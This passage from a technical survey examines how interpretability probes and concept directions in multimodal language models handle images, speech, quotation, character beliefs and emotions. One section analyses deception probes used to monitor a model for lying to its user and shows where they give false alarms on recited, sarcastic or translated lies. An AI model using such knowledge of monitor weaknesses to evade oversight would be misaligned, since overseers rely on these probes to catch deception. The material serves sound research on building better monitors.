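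These images show only that some picture fits the word's direction, not that ordinary photographs do. The hints also make some categories easy, since a random guess among four seasons would be right 25% of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. The more important problem for separating concepts from words is that many of the images contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture of it. The researchers didn't count how many. An image that fits the "Jupiter" direction by spelling out "Jupiter" is evidence that the model connects typed text with text shown in images, as CLIP's image encoder does to some extent, but it is little evidence that the direction represents the planet.

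*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for part of the disagreement. Earlier methods compared image activations with the model's input or output vectors for single tokens. *LatentLens* compares them with activations, from several layers, of words in almost three million image captions. For example, an image patch showing a building might be closest to "stories" in a caption about a tall building. The token "stories" on its own could equally mean tales, so the match in context is better evidence of a shared meaning.

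Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68% of image positions interpretable with this method, compared with 32% using input vectors and 24% using output vectors. An image position counted if any of its five nearest words was related to that part of the picture or named something elsewhere in it. Some words will fit by chance under this rule, so the difference between methods is more informative than the 68%. Some of the models used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and most of their image positions were interpretable too, so the alignment doesn't depend on an encoder already trained to match pictures with text.

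Image activations in the first layers resembled text activations from about layers 8 to 16. This makes sense because a picture has already passed through an encoder when it enters the language model, while a typed word has not yet been processed in context. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) found that, among PaliGemma-3B's input vectors, a word's nearest neighbours were mostly variants of the same word, not synonyms. Comparing pictures and text at the same early layer can therefore mean comparing a processed image with little more than a word form. A researcher should compare every image layer with every text layer, and choose the best pair using items that are not in the final test.

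Researchers can also match individual features. In an exploratory test on LLaVA 1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that the most active sparse features for pictures and text of the same class often overlapped.

### How much room a visual concept takes up

A concept's average direction can look distinctive even if individual pictures are spread widely around it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, measured this spread for 1,000 visual concepts in CLIP, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA. For each concept, they drew a region around the activations of 50 pictures, defined by a central direction, a maximum angle from it and a range of vector lengths. They then tested the region on new pictures and calculated

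separation = share of concept pictures inside / (share of concept pictures inside + share of other pictures inside).

A score of 0.5 means the region contains both groups equally often. Average scores were 0.55 and 0.53 in two CLIP image encoders and about 0.51 in the language models of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA. The regions contained about 94% of new pictures of the concept, so at a score of 0.55 they also contained roughly 77% of the other pictures.

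These scores don't show that the models fail to represent the concepts. One unusual picture can widen a region, and a linear probe may separate groups whose regions overlap almost completely. Ordinary photographs also contain many things at once. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a text-only model, the score was 0.79 for groups of related words but only 0.57 for categories of meaning that people had labelled, which suggests that words are much easier to isolate than concepts. But Tang and colleagues didn't measure the same concept in pictures and text within one model, so their results don't show whether the two representations overlap.

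### Different components for the same task

Different parts of a model could also produce a shared representation for two forms of input. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts involved in five tasks, each with an image and a text version. The tasks were counting objects, adding or subtracting two numbers, finding the colour of an object in a given place, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. The arithmetic images contained only a written calculation, so that task compared text with a picture of text. For each version, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP neuron affected the answer. They then kept the smallest set of the most important ones that preserved over 80% of the model's performance, and called this set a circuit.

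The image and text circuits for the same task shared only 18% of their components on average. The overlap was close to zero at the positions of the picture or its text equivalent, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The researchers then swapped components between the image and text circuits. Swapping those that handle the question or the answer made little difference, so different components can do the same job. When the researchers swapped those that handle the picture or its text equivalent, the circuits performed no better than when random components were used there.

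Separate components may write information about a concept along the same direction, so their separateness is poor evidence against a shared concept. The swaps suggest that processing is specific to the form of input at first and becomes more interchangeable later. They don't show which concept is being processed, or whether its representation is the same across forms of input.

A further experiment tested whether the late alignment matters. The researchers copied image activations from later layers back into earlier ones, so the model could use them sooner. Accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to the text versions. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on a factual task to 17.8 on a mood task. Doing the same with text helped less in about 79% of cases, so the extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

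### What patching between positions can show

By the middle layers, the activations at the question's text positions may already contain information from the picture. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran a model on random noise instead of the picture, but replaced the activations at the text positions with those from a run on the real picture. This recovered the right answer, and it fully restored the answer's probability on questions about spatial relations and locating things in photographs. If the replaced activations include those at the last position in the last layers, part of this result is unavoidable, because the replacement then copies the answer along with the information from the picture.

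However, when the image positions contained a real picture that supported another answer, the patched text positions did not override it on tasks where the model usually takes information directly from the image positions. The text positions contain enough information to answer, but the model doesn't necessarily use them when the picture is available, so a researcher who tests a direction only at the text positions may be testing a copy that the model isn't using.

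Shanbhag and colleagues patched activations from layers 2 to 4 of PaliGemma-3B into layers 15 to 17, the last three of its 18 layers. The output hardly changed when they patched the image positions (an average divergence of 0.20), but changed drastically when they patched the text positions (34.23). They conclude that the image representations barely change from layer to layer. But the text positions include the one from which the model predicts its next word, so overwriting them near the end is bound to disrupt the output. Overwriting the image positions that late affects the output only if the model is still using information from them. The small effect could therefore mean that the model had already extracted the image information it uses.

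None of these experiments moves a concept from a picture into a sentence. A researcher could try this by running the model on an unlabelled photograph of an iPod and measuring the activation along the "iPod" direction. The researcher would then take a typed sentence about a stapler and, after correcting for the modality gap, set the activation at "stapler" to the same value along that direction. If the model's output then describes the object as playing music, the picture and the sentence share a representation that the model can use for inference. Repeating this with a photograph of a lamp would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the sentence.

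### Pictures with the wrong caption

A photograph of an apple with the typed caption "iPod" gives the model conflicting inputs. Where the conflict can appear in the model's activations depends on the order of the picture and caption. In most of these models, though not PaliGemma, each position can use information only from earlier positions. If the picture comes first, the caption can affect activations only at its own positions and later ones, not at the picture's. If the caption comes first, it may change how the model processes the picture.

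A researcher can therefore present each pair in both orders and score it on the "iPod" direction at the image, caption and last positions. A higher score at the image positions when the caption comes first would mean that the caption has affected the representation of the picture. If the image positions still indicate an apple but the last position indicates an iPod, the model has represented the picture correctly and then followed the caption. A neutral caption such as "photo 12" provides the baseline, and the reverse pair, an iPod captioned "apple", controls for a general preference for iPods.

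The question "What is this?" can be answered from either the picture or the caption, so asking separately what the picture shows and what the caption says helps reveal whether the model keeps both. A model may also answer from general expectations without using either one. When Shanbhag and colleagues suppressed the 20 attention heads that attended most to the image, a judge model's rating of caption accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. The model could apparently answer many of those questions without much help from these heads. Using an unexpected object makes it easier to detect answers based on general expectations, since those expectations won't suggest the object.

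### Speech carries words, tone and a voice together

A direction found in text may transfer to speech because the model has in effect transcribed the recording. To show that a model also represents how someone speaks, a researcher needs a property that the words don't determine. Emphasis is a good candidate because two people can stress different words in the same sentence. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested how much information text and speech models contain about emphasis.

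They used audiobook recordings in which software had labelled each word as unstressed, prominent or very prominent, based on pitch, loudness and duration. They then trained the same kind of small recurrent network on each model's activations to predict the labels.

| Activations used | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder | recording | 84.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio's language model | recording | 76.5% |
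| Best unmodified text model | text | 68.0% |
| A random vector for each word | text | 66.6% |

The best text model fine-tuned for the task reached 68.8%, compared with 62.0% from giving each word its most common label in the training data. The random vectors contain no information about language, so most of the text classifiers' performance could come from learning which words speakers usually stress.

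The text and speech results are fairly comparable. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the same labels for both and almost exactly the same test words. The text classifiers had more training data, but still scored about 67% when trained on the smaller set that the speech classifiers used. However, the labels were computed from the recordings, which favours models that receive audio. People listening to the recordings might have judged the emphasis differently.

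The researchers also estimated how well any text model could do. Suppose that, given the text, a word receives label l with probability p_l. Two independent readers then agree with probability Σp_l², while the best guess from the text is right with probability max p_l. These satisfy

Σp_l² ≤ max p_l ≤ √(Σp_l²).

Readers of the same text agreed on 63.8% of the labels, so the best possible text model should score between 63.8% and √0.638 = 79.9%. The audio encoder's 84.2% is above this range, but the language model's 76.5% is within it. None of the text models tested came close to 76.5%, so the language model very likely retains information about the sound, though its accuracy alone doesn't prove it.

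Comparing two readers of the same text is a stricter test. A classifier on the encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, was given one reader's recording. Its emphasis labels matched that reader on 80.3% of words and the other reader on 65.8%. A text classifier matched them on 67.4% and 70.6%. The Whisper classifier was therefore following the individual reading, although the sample had only 143 utterances. Running this test on Qwen2-Audio's language model would show whether that model retains the reader's emphasis. With linear probes, emphasis was easiest to decode at layer 3 of the model's 32 layers and gradually harder after that.

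A model can represent information about the voice without using it in its answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio to label the words, it scored 39.2% with the recording and 43.1% with only the text. Always choosing "unstressed" would have scored 48.0%. The model often failed to follow the instructions, so this isn't clear evidence that it ignored the voice. They also cite two other 2026 studies of audio models in which information about the speaker's delivery disappeared before the output or had no effect on the answers.

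When models identify emotion in speech, their answers tend to follow the words more than the tone of voice. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro made some use of the voice, but when the words and tone agreed, it did slightly worse with recordings than with transcripts. The recordings should have helped if it had used the tone well.

Recordings in which the words and the tone of voice convey different emotions would be a stronger test. Actors could say "I got the job" sadly and "The dog died" cheerfully, then repeat each sentence in a tone that fits it. Suppose that on 100 conflicting recordings a model names the emotion in the words 60 times, the one in the voice 20 times and something else 20 times. Of the 80 answers that match either cue, 20 (25%) match the voice. Researchers should ask the model how the speaker sounds, because a question about how she feels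 may have no single right answer if she could be joking.

The same recordings can test a direction. If a researcher finds a sadness direction using written stories, "I got the job" in a sad voice should activate it if the direction tracks sadness in any form, while "The dog died" in a cheerful voice should activate it if it tracks sad subjects. Each actor must again record every combination. (Whose sadness the model represents is a separate question.)

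### Deciding between a shared concept, a shared word and parallel representations

The tests are most useful in an order that lets each result determine how to read the next:

1. Find one direction from written descriptions that avoid the concept's name, another from photographs without writing and, for concepts that can be heard, a third from recordings that don't name it.
2. Test each direction on new examples of the same form. If it fails there, its failure on another form means nothing.
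3. Apply each direction unchanged to the other forms, correcting for the modality gap and trying different pairs of layers. Use one set of items to choose the layers and another for the final result.
4. Use the crossed cells to separate the concept from its name, including pictures of different things with the same name.
5. If transfer fails, fit a rotation between the forms on other concepts and apply it to this one. Li and colleagues got well above chance with as few as 297 training pairs.
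6. Patch the part of the activation along the direction from one form into another, and test what the model infers as well as which word it writes.

The table gives the clearest version of each outcome, using the bat as the concept.

| Test | Shared concept | Shared word | Parallel representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text direction on photographs of the animal | Works | Works once the model has named the picture | Fails |
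| The same direction on photographs of cricket bats | Low scores | High scores | No consistent pattern |
| The same direction on "the flying mammal that hangs upside down" | High scores | Low scores, unless the model supplies the name | High scores |
| Rotation fitted on other concepts | Not needed | Doesn't separate the animal from the cricket bat | Makes the direction transfer |
| Patching from a photograph into a sentence | The model infers that the thing flies | The model writes "bat", but may mean either kind | Little effect without the rotation |

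If the direction still fails after rotation, the two representations may have different layouts, or the rotation may have been fitted to too few examples. The result can also change with depth. A model might have parallel representations of bats in its first layers, a shared concept in the middle and a shared word near the output, where it is about to write "bat". Researchers should report the result for each pair of layers, since an average over the whole model could hide these differences.

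## Separating what is quoted or mentioned from what is asserted

Synonyms, descriptions and translations help separate a concept from its word, but they can't separate a claim from a quotation of that claim. "The bridge is unsafe" has the same words and meaning whether an engineer writes it in her report or a newspaper quotes her to show that she was wrong. The only difference is who, if anyone, vouches for it. A direction that tracks the concept of danger should be active in both cases, so someone who used it to monitor what a text claims would get a false alarm from the newspaper, even though the direction had passed every test for tracking the concept.

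### One sentence in six frames

A frame is whatever surrounds a sentence and shows how to interpret it. The table shows one sentence in six frames, each in four forms.

| Frame | Text | Screenshot | Speech bubble | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The bridge is unsafe. | An engineer's own post | The author of a factual comic, drawn speaking to the reader | An engineer reading out her own report |
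| Denied | It is false that the bridge is unsafe. | The same post, beginning "It is false that" | The same bubble, beginning "It is false that" | The same report, with "It is false that" before the sentence |
| Quoted with approval | Maria was right to say, "The bridge is unsafe." | Maria's post, shared under the heading "Maria is right" | Maria's bubble, below the caption "Maria is right" | A newsreader says "Maria is right" and plays a clip of her |
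| Quoted to be rejected | Maria was wrong to say, "The bridge is unsafe." | The same post under "Maria is wrong" | The same bubble below "Maria is wrong" | The same clip after "Maria is wrong" |
| Mentioned as words | "The bridge is unsafe" has four words. | A grammar worksheet | A cartoon in a textbook that asks for the verb | A language teacher asking a class to repeat it |
| Spoken in fiction | In the play, a guard says, "The bridge is unsafe." | A page of the script | A guard in a fantasy comic | A guard in a radio play |

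A unit that tracks only the idea of an unsafe bridge should be active in all six frames. One that tracks what the author claims should be active only for the asserted sentence and the approving quotation. Comparing the two quotations from Maria is a better way to tell these units apart than comparing the asserted sentence with the rejected quotation, since both of Maria's have quotation marks and the same speaker. In the other comparison, a unit that becomes inactive inside quotation marks would show the same difference as one that tracks the author's claims.

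If two versions of a text differ in the words "right" and "wrong", a probe could use those words to tell them apart. One way to avoid this is to begin one version with "Maria is reliable and Tom is not" and the other with "Tom is reliable and Maria is not", then continue both with "Maria says, 'The bridge is unsafe.'" The two versions contain the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier can't distinguish them.

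Screenshots add another person to keep track of. If a user uploads Maria's post saying the bridge is unsafe and asks what it means, only Maria has asserted that the bridge is unsafe. Recordings have no quotation marks, so the listener has to rely on the introduction, a pause or a change of voice to recognize a quotation.

### Names that can't be exchanged

An early test of whether models distinguish what is asserted from what is only quoted or mentioned used reports of what people want or believe. Someone can believe that a man speaks Lao without believing that he speaks the official language of Laos. Philosophers call such contexts referentially opaque.

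*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* trained probes to tell from a pair of sentences whether swapping a name for a description of the same thing preserved the truth conditions. It used the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT, text-only models that were already a few years old in 2022. The test included only names and descriptions that the model could match. On simple sentences, the probes scored 100% for both models, but they could have done this by spotting verbs like "wants".

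The researchers therefore joined an ordinary clause to an opaque one, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" gives an equivalent sentence, but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" doesn't. The verbs are the same in both cases, so the probe must relate the replaced name to its verb. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes labelled most pairs "equivalent". For GPT-2, they correctly classified 85.3% of the equivalent pairs and 15.5% of the others.

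The drop from 100% shows that a verb alone can be enough to reveal the answer. The low scores are weaker evidence about the models, since the probe received only one vector per sentence. Newer models are better at linking two names for the same thing. Sakata and colleagues found that in Llama-2 7B, the representations of an entity's different names were poorly grouped in the input vectors but much better grouped by layer 8. In a report of someone's beliefs, a model also has to track which of those names the person would recognise.

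### Decoding what a character believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) later tested whether the activations of text-only models distinguish what a character believes from what is true in the story. They used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk. A coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The story is followed by a statement about what the jug contains, with one label for whether the statement is true and another for whether Noor would believe it.

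| | "The jug contains almond milk" | "The jug contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and she believes it | False, and she doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see it | True, but she doesn't believe it | False, but she believes it |

The researchers trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, at the last token of the statement. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at what the character believed, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

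Suppose a head encoded only whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap, as two separate directions. A linear probe can add these up, but no weighted sum gets more than three of the table's four cells right, or 75%. If a probe scores higher than that on a head, the head probably encodes some combination of the two facts, although the combination needn't be a belief. It could be a rule such as "if she didn't see, choose the milk that the story names first".

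To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues steered the heads whose probes were most accurate while the model answered questions about the characters' beliefs. They scaled each steering direction by how much the head's activations vary along it. The table shows Mistral's accuracy. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model was right both when the character saw the change and when the character didn't.

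| Direction added | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The random directions are a useful control because they were applied to the same kind of heads and had almost no effect. The direction that worked represents a disagreement between the character and the facts, but the direction for the character's belief alone had no useful effect.

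The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are less convincing. The same kind of direction raised its accuracy on mistaken characters from 47% to 74%, but lowered it on informed ones from 73% to 63%, and the "both" figure rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek answer more often that the character was mistaken, without making it better at distinguishing mistaken characters from informed ones. Mistral's rise from 31% to 58% is harder to explain as a shift toward one answer.

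Zhu and colleagues describe the label for what is true as the model's own belief. It might be, but the label only records what is true in the story, and a model can represent that without accepting it as true of the world. The stories also contain no quotations. The study is still relevant because changing one earlier clause changes who would accept the statement, while the statement stays the same.

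### Probes that pick up Alice's opinion

Some researchers have tried to find what a model knows without labelling any examples as true or false. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question and makes two texts, one ending in each answer. A probe assigns the texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Since exactly one of them should be true, training minimises

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

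The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, pointed out that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy both conditions. Suppose the text gives the opinion of someone called Alice. A probe could set p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when she favours the first answer, and the reverse when she favours the second. Both terms would then be zero, whether or not Alice is right.

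Experiments on text-only models confirmed that this happens. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After each review, the researchers inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random so that her opinion was unrelated to the review. In Chinchilla-70B, contrast-consistent search and two other methods that don't use labels then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. A probe trained on labelled reviews still worked well, so the activations still encoded the sentiment, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

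The test doesn't show whether the probes follow Alice's opinion or what the text implies about the review, because the prompt quoted her with approval, describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Repeating the test with an Alice who is always wrong would distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked an opinion at all. Each text ended in "positive" or "negative", so a direction that detects whether this last word matches the word in Alice's sentence would give the same results. Having Alice say instead that she would happily watch the film again would remove the matching word.

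Another of their experiments comes close to doing this. The model had to identify the topic of a text, after a few examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers on purpose. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the right topic. The prompt didn't state Alice's answer for the final text, so the probes that predicted it can't have been matching a stated opinion.

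*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a way to make such probes less sensitive to distracting features, but reports that prompting a model to simulate someone else can still affect them. More labels would help only if they come from texts in which the character is wrong. If Alice is right in every training example, a supervised probe can learn her opinion as easily as the truth.

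### Mistaking mention for use

People who argue against hateful or false claims often have to repeat them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can distinguish repeating a claim to rebut it from asserting it. They used pairs of harmful statements and replies written to counter them, such as a claim that vaccines alter DNA and a reply explaining why that is wrong. Across the 1,826 pairs they examined, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement it countered averaged 3.44 words.

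The researchers asked models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. The table gives the error rates for two of the models.

| Model | Topic | Mention taken for use | Use taken for mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hate speech | 20.00% | 4.44% |
| GPT-4 | Misinformation | 23.44% | 3.89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hate speech | 6.82% | 20.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Misinformation | 8.05% | 49.76% |

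On hate speech, the two error rates average nearly the same for both models (12.22% and 13.48%), so much of the difference between them comes from which answer each tends to give. Reporting only one of the error rates would make either model look better or worse than it is.

When asked directly whether a text was harmful, GPT-4 labelled 8.89% of the replies as hate speech and 10.21% as misinformation. Its error rate was 15.78% on the replies it had misclassified as use and 4.54% on those it had recognised as mention. It misjudged 25.00% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 9.84% of those that didn't. Gligorić and colleagues had expected more errors on replies with quotation marks, because people tend to use verbatim quotes for more severe language. Measuring the effect of the quotation marks themselves would require a comparison in which nothing else changes.

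GPT-4 did much better when the prompt included a definition of the distinction, examples and an instruction to reason step by step. It then labelled only 1.55% of the replies as hate speech and 4.18% as misinformation, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.00% to 77.61%. The model's weights hadn't changed, so its earlier mistakes don't show that it was unable to represent the difference. It may have represented the difference without using it, or worked it out only when prompted to. Choosing between these explanations would require looking at activations, because the experiments measured only the model's answers.

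### Deception probes and recited lies

Deception probes, which read a model's activations, can give false alarms when the model repeats a lie without trying to fool anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two such probes in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like failures of AI. Other researchers had trained both probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a text-only model, one using instructions to complete facts honestly or deceptively and the other using role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

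The researchers wrote prompts that the model answered honestly, at least towards the user. One asked it to play an actor in rehearsal and recite a student's false excuse to a teacher. Others asked for a sarcastic answer, a round of "Wrong Answers Only", or a translation of someone else's lie. Any alarm on these prompts therefore counted as a false positive.

| Prompt | False positives |
|---|---|
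| Sarcasm, "Wrong Answers Only", counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% for both probes |
| Answering as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
| Answering as an alien, translating, paraphrasing | Below 36% for both probes |

The recital is the most useful case for studying quotation because the researchers took lines the model had produced as lies and changed the situation around them. They conclude that these probes can't distinguish a lie from an actor's line. That is a serious fault in a monitor meant to detect a model deceiving its user.

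The probes may be detecting more than words. In the rehearsal, one character lies to another, so a probe that tracks whether anyone in the scene is being deceptive would be right to respond. Having the student recite a true excuse in the same play would test this. The false-positive rates also don't show whether real lies score higher than recited ones. If real lies do score higher, the activations contain some information about whether a statement is asserted or only recited, and a better threshold could use it.

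The lower rates for translation and paraphrase are also hard to interpret. The researchers averaged each probe's score over the whole response, and in their examples the model adds its own remarks before or after the line. If a 20-token line scores 5 at every token and 30 tokens of explanation score 0, the average is 2. With a threshold of 3, the explanation prevents a false alarm even though the line itself still scores 5. The alien may have caused few alarms because it answered correctly, as it does in the paper's example, where it says that the largest country is Russia.

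*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which interpreted its deception probes as detecting intent, attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the choice of instruction. Both sets of results would make sense if such probes partly track being told to say something false. Sarcasm, the guessing game and the recital all involve that instruction but no attempt to mislead. Training on lies and recitals together, with the same lines in both, would force a probe to use something other than that instruction.

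A recited lie means the same as the original lie, but a question about killing a Python process doesn't mean the same as a threat. The false alarms on that question were therefore a different problem, and examples with harmless meanings won't teach a probe to recognise quotation.

### What a correct attribution implies

Language models can often identify who is speaking in a novel. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3 8B, a text-only model, by giving it long passages with numbered quotations and a list of the characters. The model identified the right speaker for 90.6% of quotations in one set of 22 English novels and 88.5% in another set of six. On a recent novel outside its training data, the larger Llama-3 70B made three mistakes in 1,442 quotations.

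Llama-3 8B might have attributed quotations by remembering famous books instead of following the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the speaker's name in a passage with a name that doesn't occur in the book and checked which name the model gave. The model attributed quotations more accurately in books where it tended to follow the altered passage (correlation 0.52), but not noticeably more so in books it seemed to remember (0.09). Its answers therefore probably depended mostly on the text.

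This shows that the model can identify the speaker by the time it answers, but not that its activations at the quoted words encode who is speaking. In *Pride and Prejudice*, "said he" comes after Mr Bennet's remark about an etiquette he despises. Llama processes text from left to right, so those two words can't have affected the activations at the remark. The earlier context may already suggest who is speaking, but the model could also identify the speaker only when asked, using both that context and "said he". The prompt also had the model reason in writing, so it could have used its own text to keep track of speakers.

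Representing who said something is also different from representing whether the author endorses it. A model may represent that Maria said the bridge is unsafe without representing that the author disagrees with her. Even if it represents both, a probe for danger may read a direction that encodes neither.

A wrong attribution is also limited evidence of what the model represented at the quoted words. The model may have represented the speaker there and lost the information later, or it may have misread the question. To find out, a researcher has to measure the representation at those words.

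### Changing only the frame

The most direct test keeps the quoted words the same, changes only the frame, and measures activations at the quotation and after it. In a typed version, the text could be:

- "Maria is reliable and Tom is not. Maria says, 'The bridge is unsafe.' It is now noon."
- "Tom is reliable and Maria is not. Maria says, 'The bridge is unsafe.' It is now noon."

The frame comes first so it can affect the quotation. The sentence about noon is the same in both versions, so any difference there must come from earlier in the text. Swapping the names in half the items prevents a preference for one name from affecting the result. The researcher then scores the activations at "unsafe" and "noon" on the direction under test. The scores below are invented.

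| What the direction tracks | At "unsafe": Maria reliable / unreliable | At "noon": Maria reliable / unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of an unsafe bridge | 6 / 6 | 3 / 3 |
| The text's own claim, already marked at the quotation | 6 / 1 | 3 / 0.5 |
| The idea at the quotation, and the text's claim afterwards | 6 / 6 | 3 / 0.5 |

Someone who measured only at the quotation would conclude from the bottom row that the direction doesn't respond to the frame. Measurements at "noon" alone wouldn't distinguish that row from the one above it. A monitor would need to read different positions in the two cases.

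The frame may also change the score for reasons unrelated to the bridge. To correct for this, the researcher repeats the test with a sentence such as "The soup is hot" and calculates

frame effect = (reliable − unreliable, bridge) − (reliable − unreliable, soup).

If the scores at "noon" differ by 2.5 for the bridge and by 0.5 for the soup, the effect specific to the bridge is 2. In another useful item, Maria says "The bridge is safe". If the direction tracks what the text implies about danger, its score should now be higher when she is unreliable, even though nobody has said "unsafe".

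Researchers can check the procedure by moving the sentence about reliability to the end. In a model that reads from left to right, the scores at "unsafe" must then be identical in the two versions, apart from rounding errors. Any larger difference means the researcher has made a mistake, such as reading the score at the wrong position.

Some models may work out whether the text endorses a quoted claim only when they need to, so the researcher can add a question about whether the bridge is safe and measure again just before the answer. At that point, a direction might respond to the word "no" that the model is about to write, so half of the items should ask whether the bridge is unsafe. Patching can then show which positions matter. If copying the activations at the quotation from the version with a reliable source into the version with an unreliable one changes the answer, those activations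 carry some information about whether the claim is endorsed. If only copying later positions changes the answer, the model has probably combined the quotation with the surrounding text after reading it.

None of the studies of quotation, belief and deception above used images or audio, so their error rates are weak evidence about screenshots and recordings. The same test would work on a comic panel if the speech bubble's pixels stay the same and only the caption changes. Image encoders usually let every patch attend to every other patch, so a caption below the bubble can affect the activations at the bubble's words even though a reader sees the caption later. The same caption typed after the picture can't affect those activations in most multimodal language models. Comparing a caption inside the picture with the same words typed before and after the picture would help show where the model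 combines the caption with the bubble's words.

For a recording, the researcher can splice the same clip of Maria into two news reports, one that introduces her as reliable and one that introduces her as unreliable, so that her words, voice and tone are identical in both. This leaves out a cue that listeners often rely on, since people may imitate or mock someone they disagree with when quoting them. To test whether the model uses that cue, the researcher could separately record one actor reading the sentence both sincerely and mockingly. Any difference might come from the tone itself, though, so those results shouldn't be averaged with the results from the spliced recordings.

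## Separating the concept from the state of whoever is speaking

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord is furious with me, and I can't stop laughing about it." Directions for anger and amusement will probably both be active somewhere in this sentence. We can't tell from those activations whether the model has represented the landlord as angry and the user as amused, or has represented only that the text is about anger and amusement. The model must also write a reply, which may be neither angry nor amused.

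*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the model. They found directions for 171 emotions and then tried to work out whose emotions the directions represent. Their controlled tests all used text, so the results are only indirect evidence about faces and voices.

### Building 171 emotion directions

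The researchers had Claude write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion, from "blissful" to "vindictive". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 1,200. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one story written for "desperate", a man whose rent payment has bounced takes his games console and headphones to a pawn shop.

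For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions.

These emotion directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on neutral dialogues, took enough of the top principal components of its activations to explain half the variance, and projected them out of each emotion direction.

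If neutral dialogues differ mainly in whether they contain computer code, for example, this cleaning step makes the emotion directions insensitive to code. It can't remove anything that is common in emotional stories but rare in neutral dialogues, such as sweating palms. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds probably remain, and report that the uncleaned directions gave qualitatively similar results. They took most of their measurements at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

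### Testing the directions against wording

The first test used twelve user messages that each suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, someone is trying to break in and the user's phone is almost dead. The researchers measured each direction at the colon after "Assistant", which is the last token before Claude's reply. The intended emotion generally stood out, but the "loving" direction was active for all twelve messages, including the one about the break-in. The activations at that position may reflect the sympathetic reply Claude is about to write more than how the user feels.

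Leaving out an emotion's name doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how far this vocabulary alone could go. He represented each story by the average of its static word vectors, which are fixed for each word and ignore context and word order. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so he used ones from an independent replication, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 12 emotions using the same prompt. (Of 1,300 texts generated, 493 had to go, almost all because they named an emotion.)

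Barenholtz built the emotion directions in the same way and tested them on held-out topics. A story with the right emotion scored higher than one with another emotion 84 to 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even directions made only from the emotion's name did so 75 to 80% of the time. The same method worked on comments written by people, and excluding every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the score by only about one percentage point.

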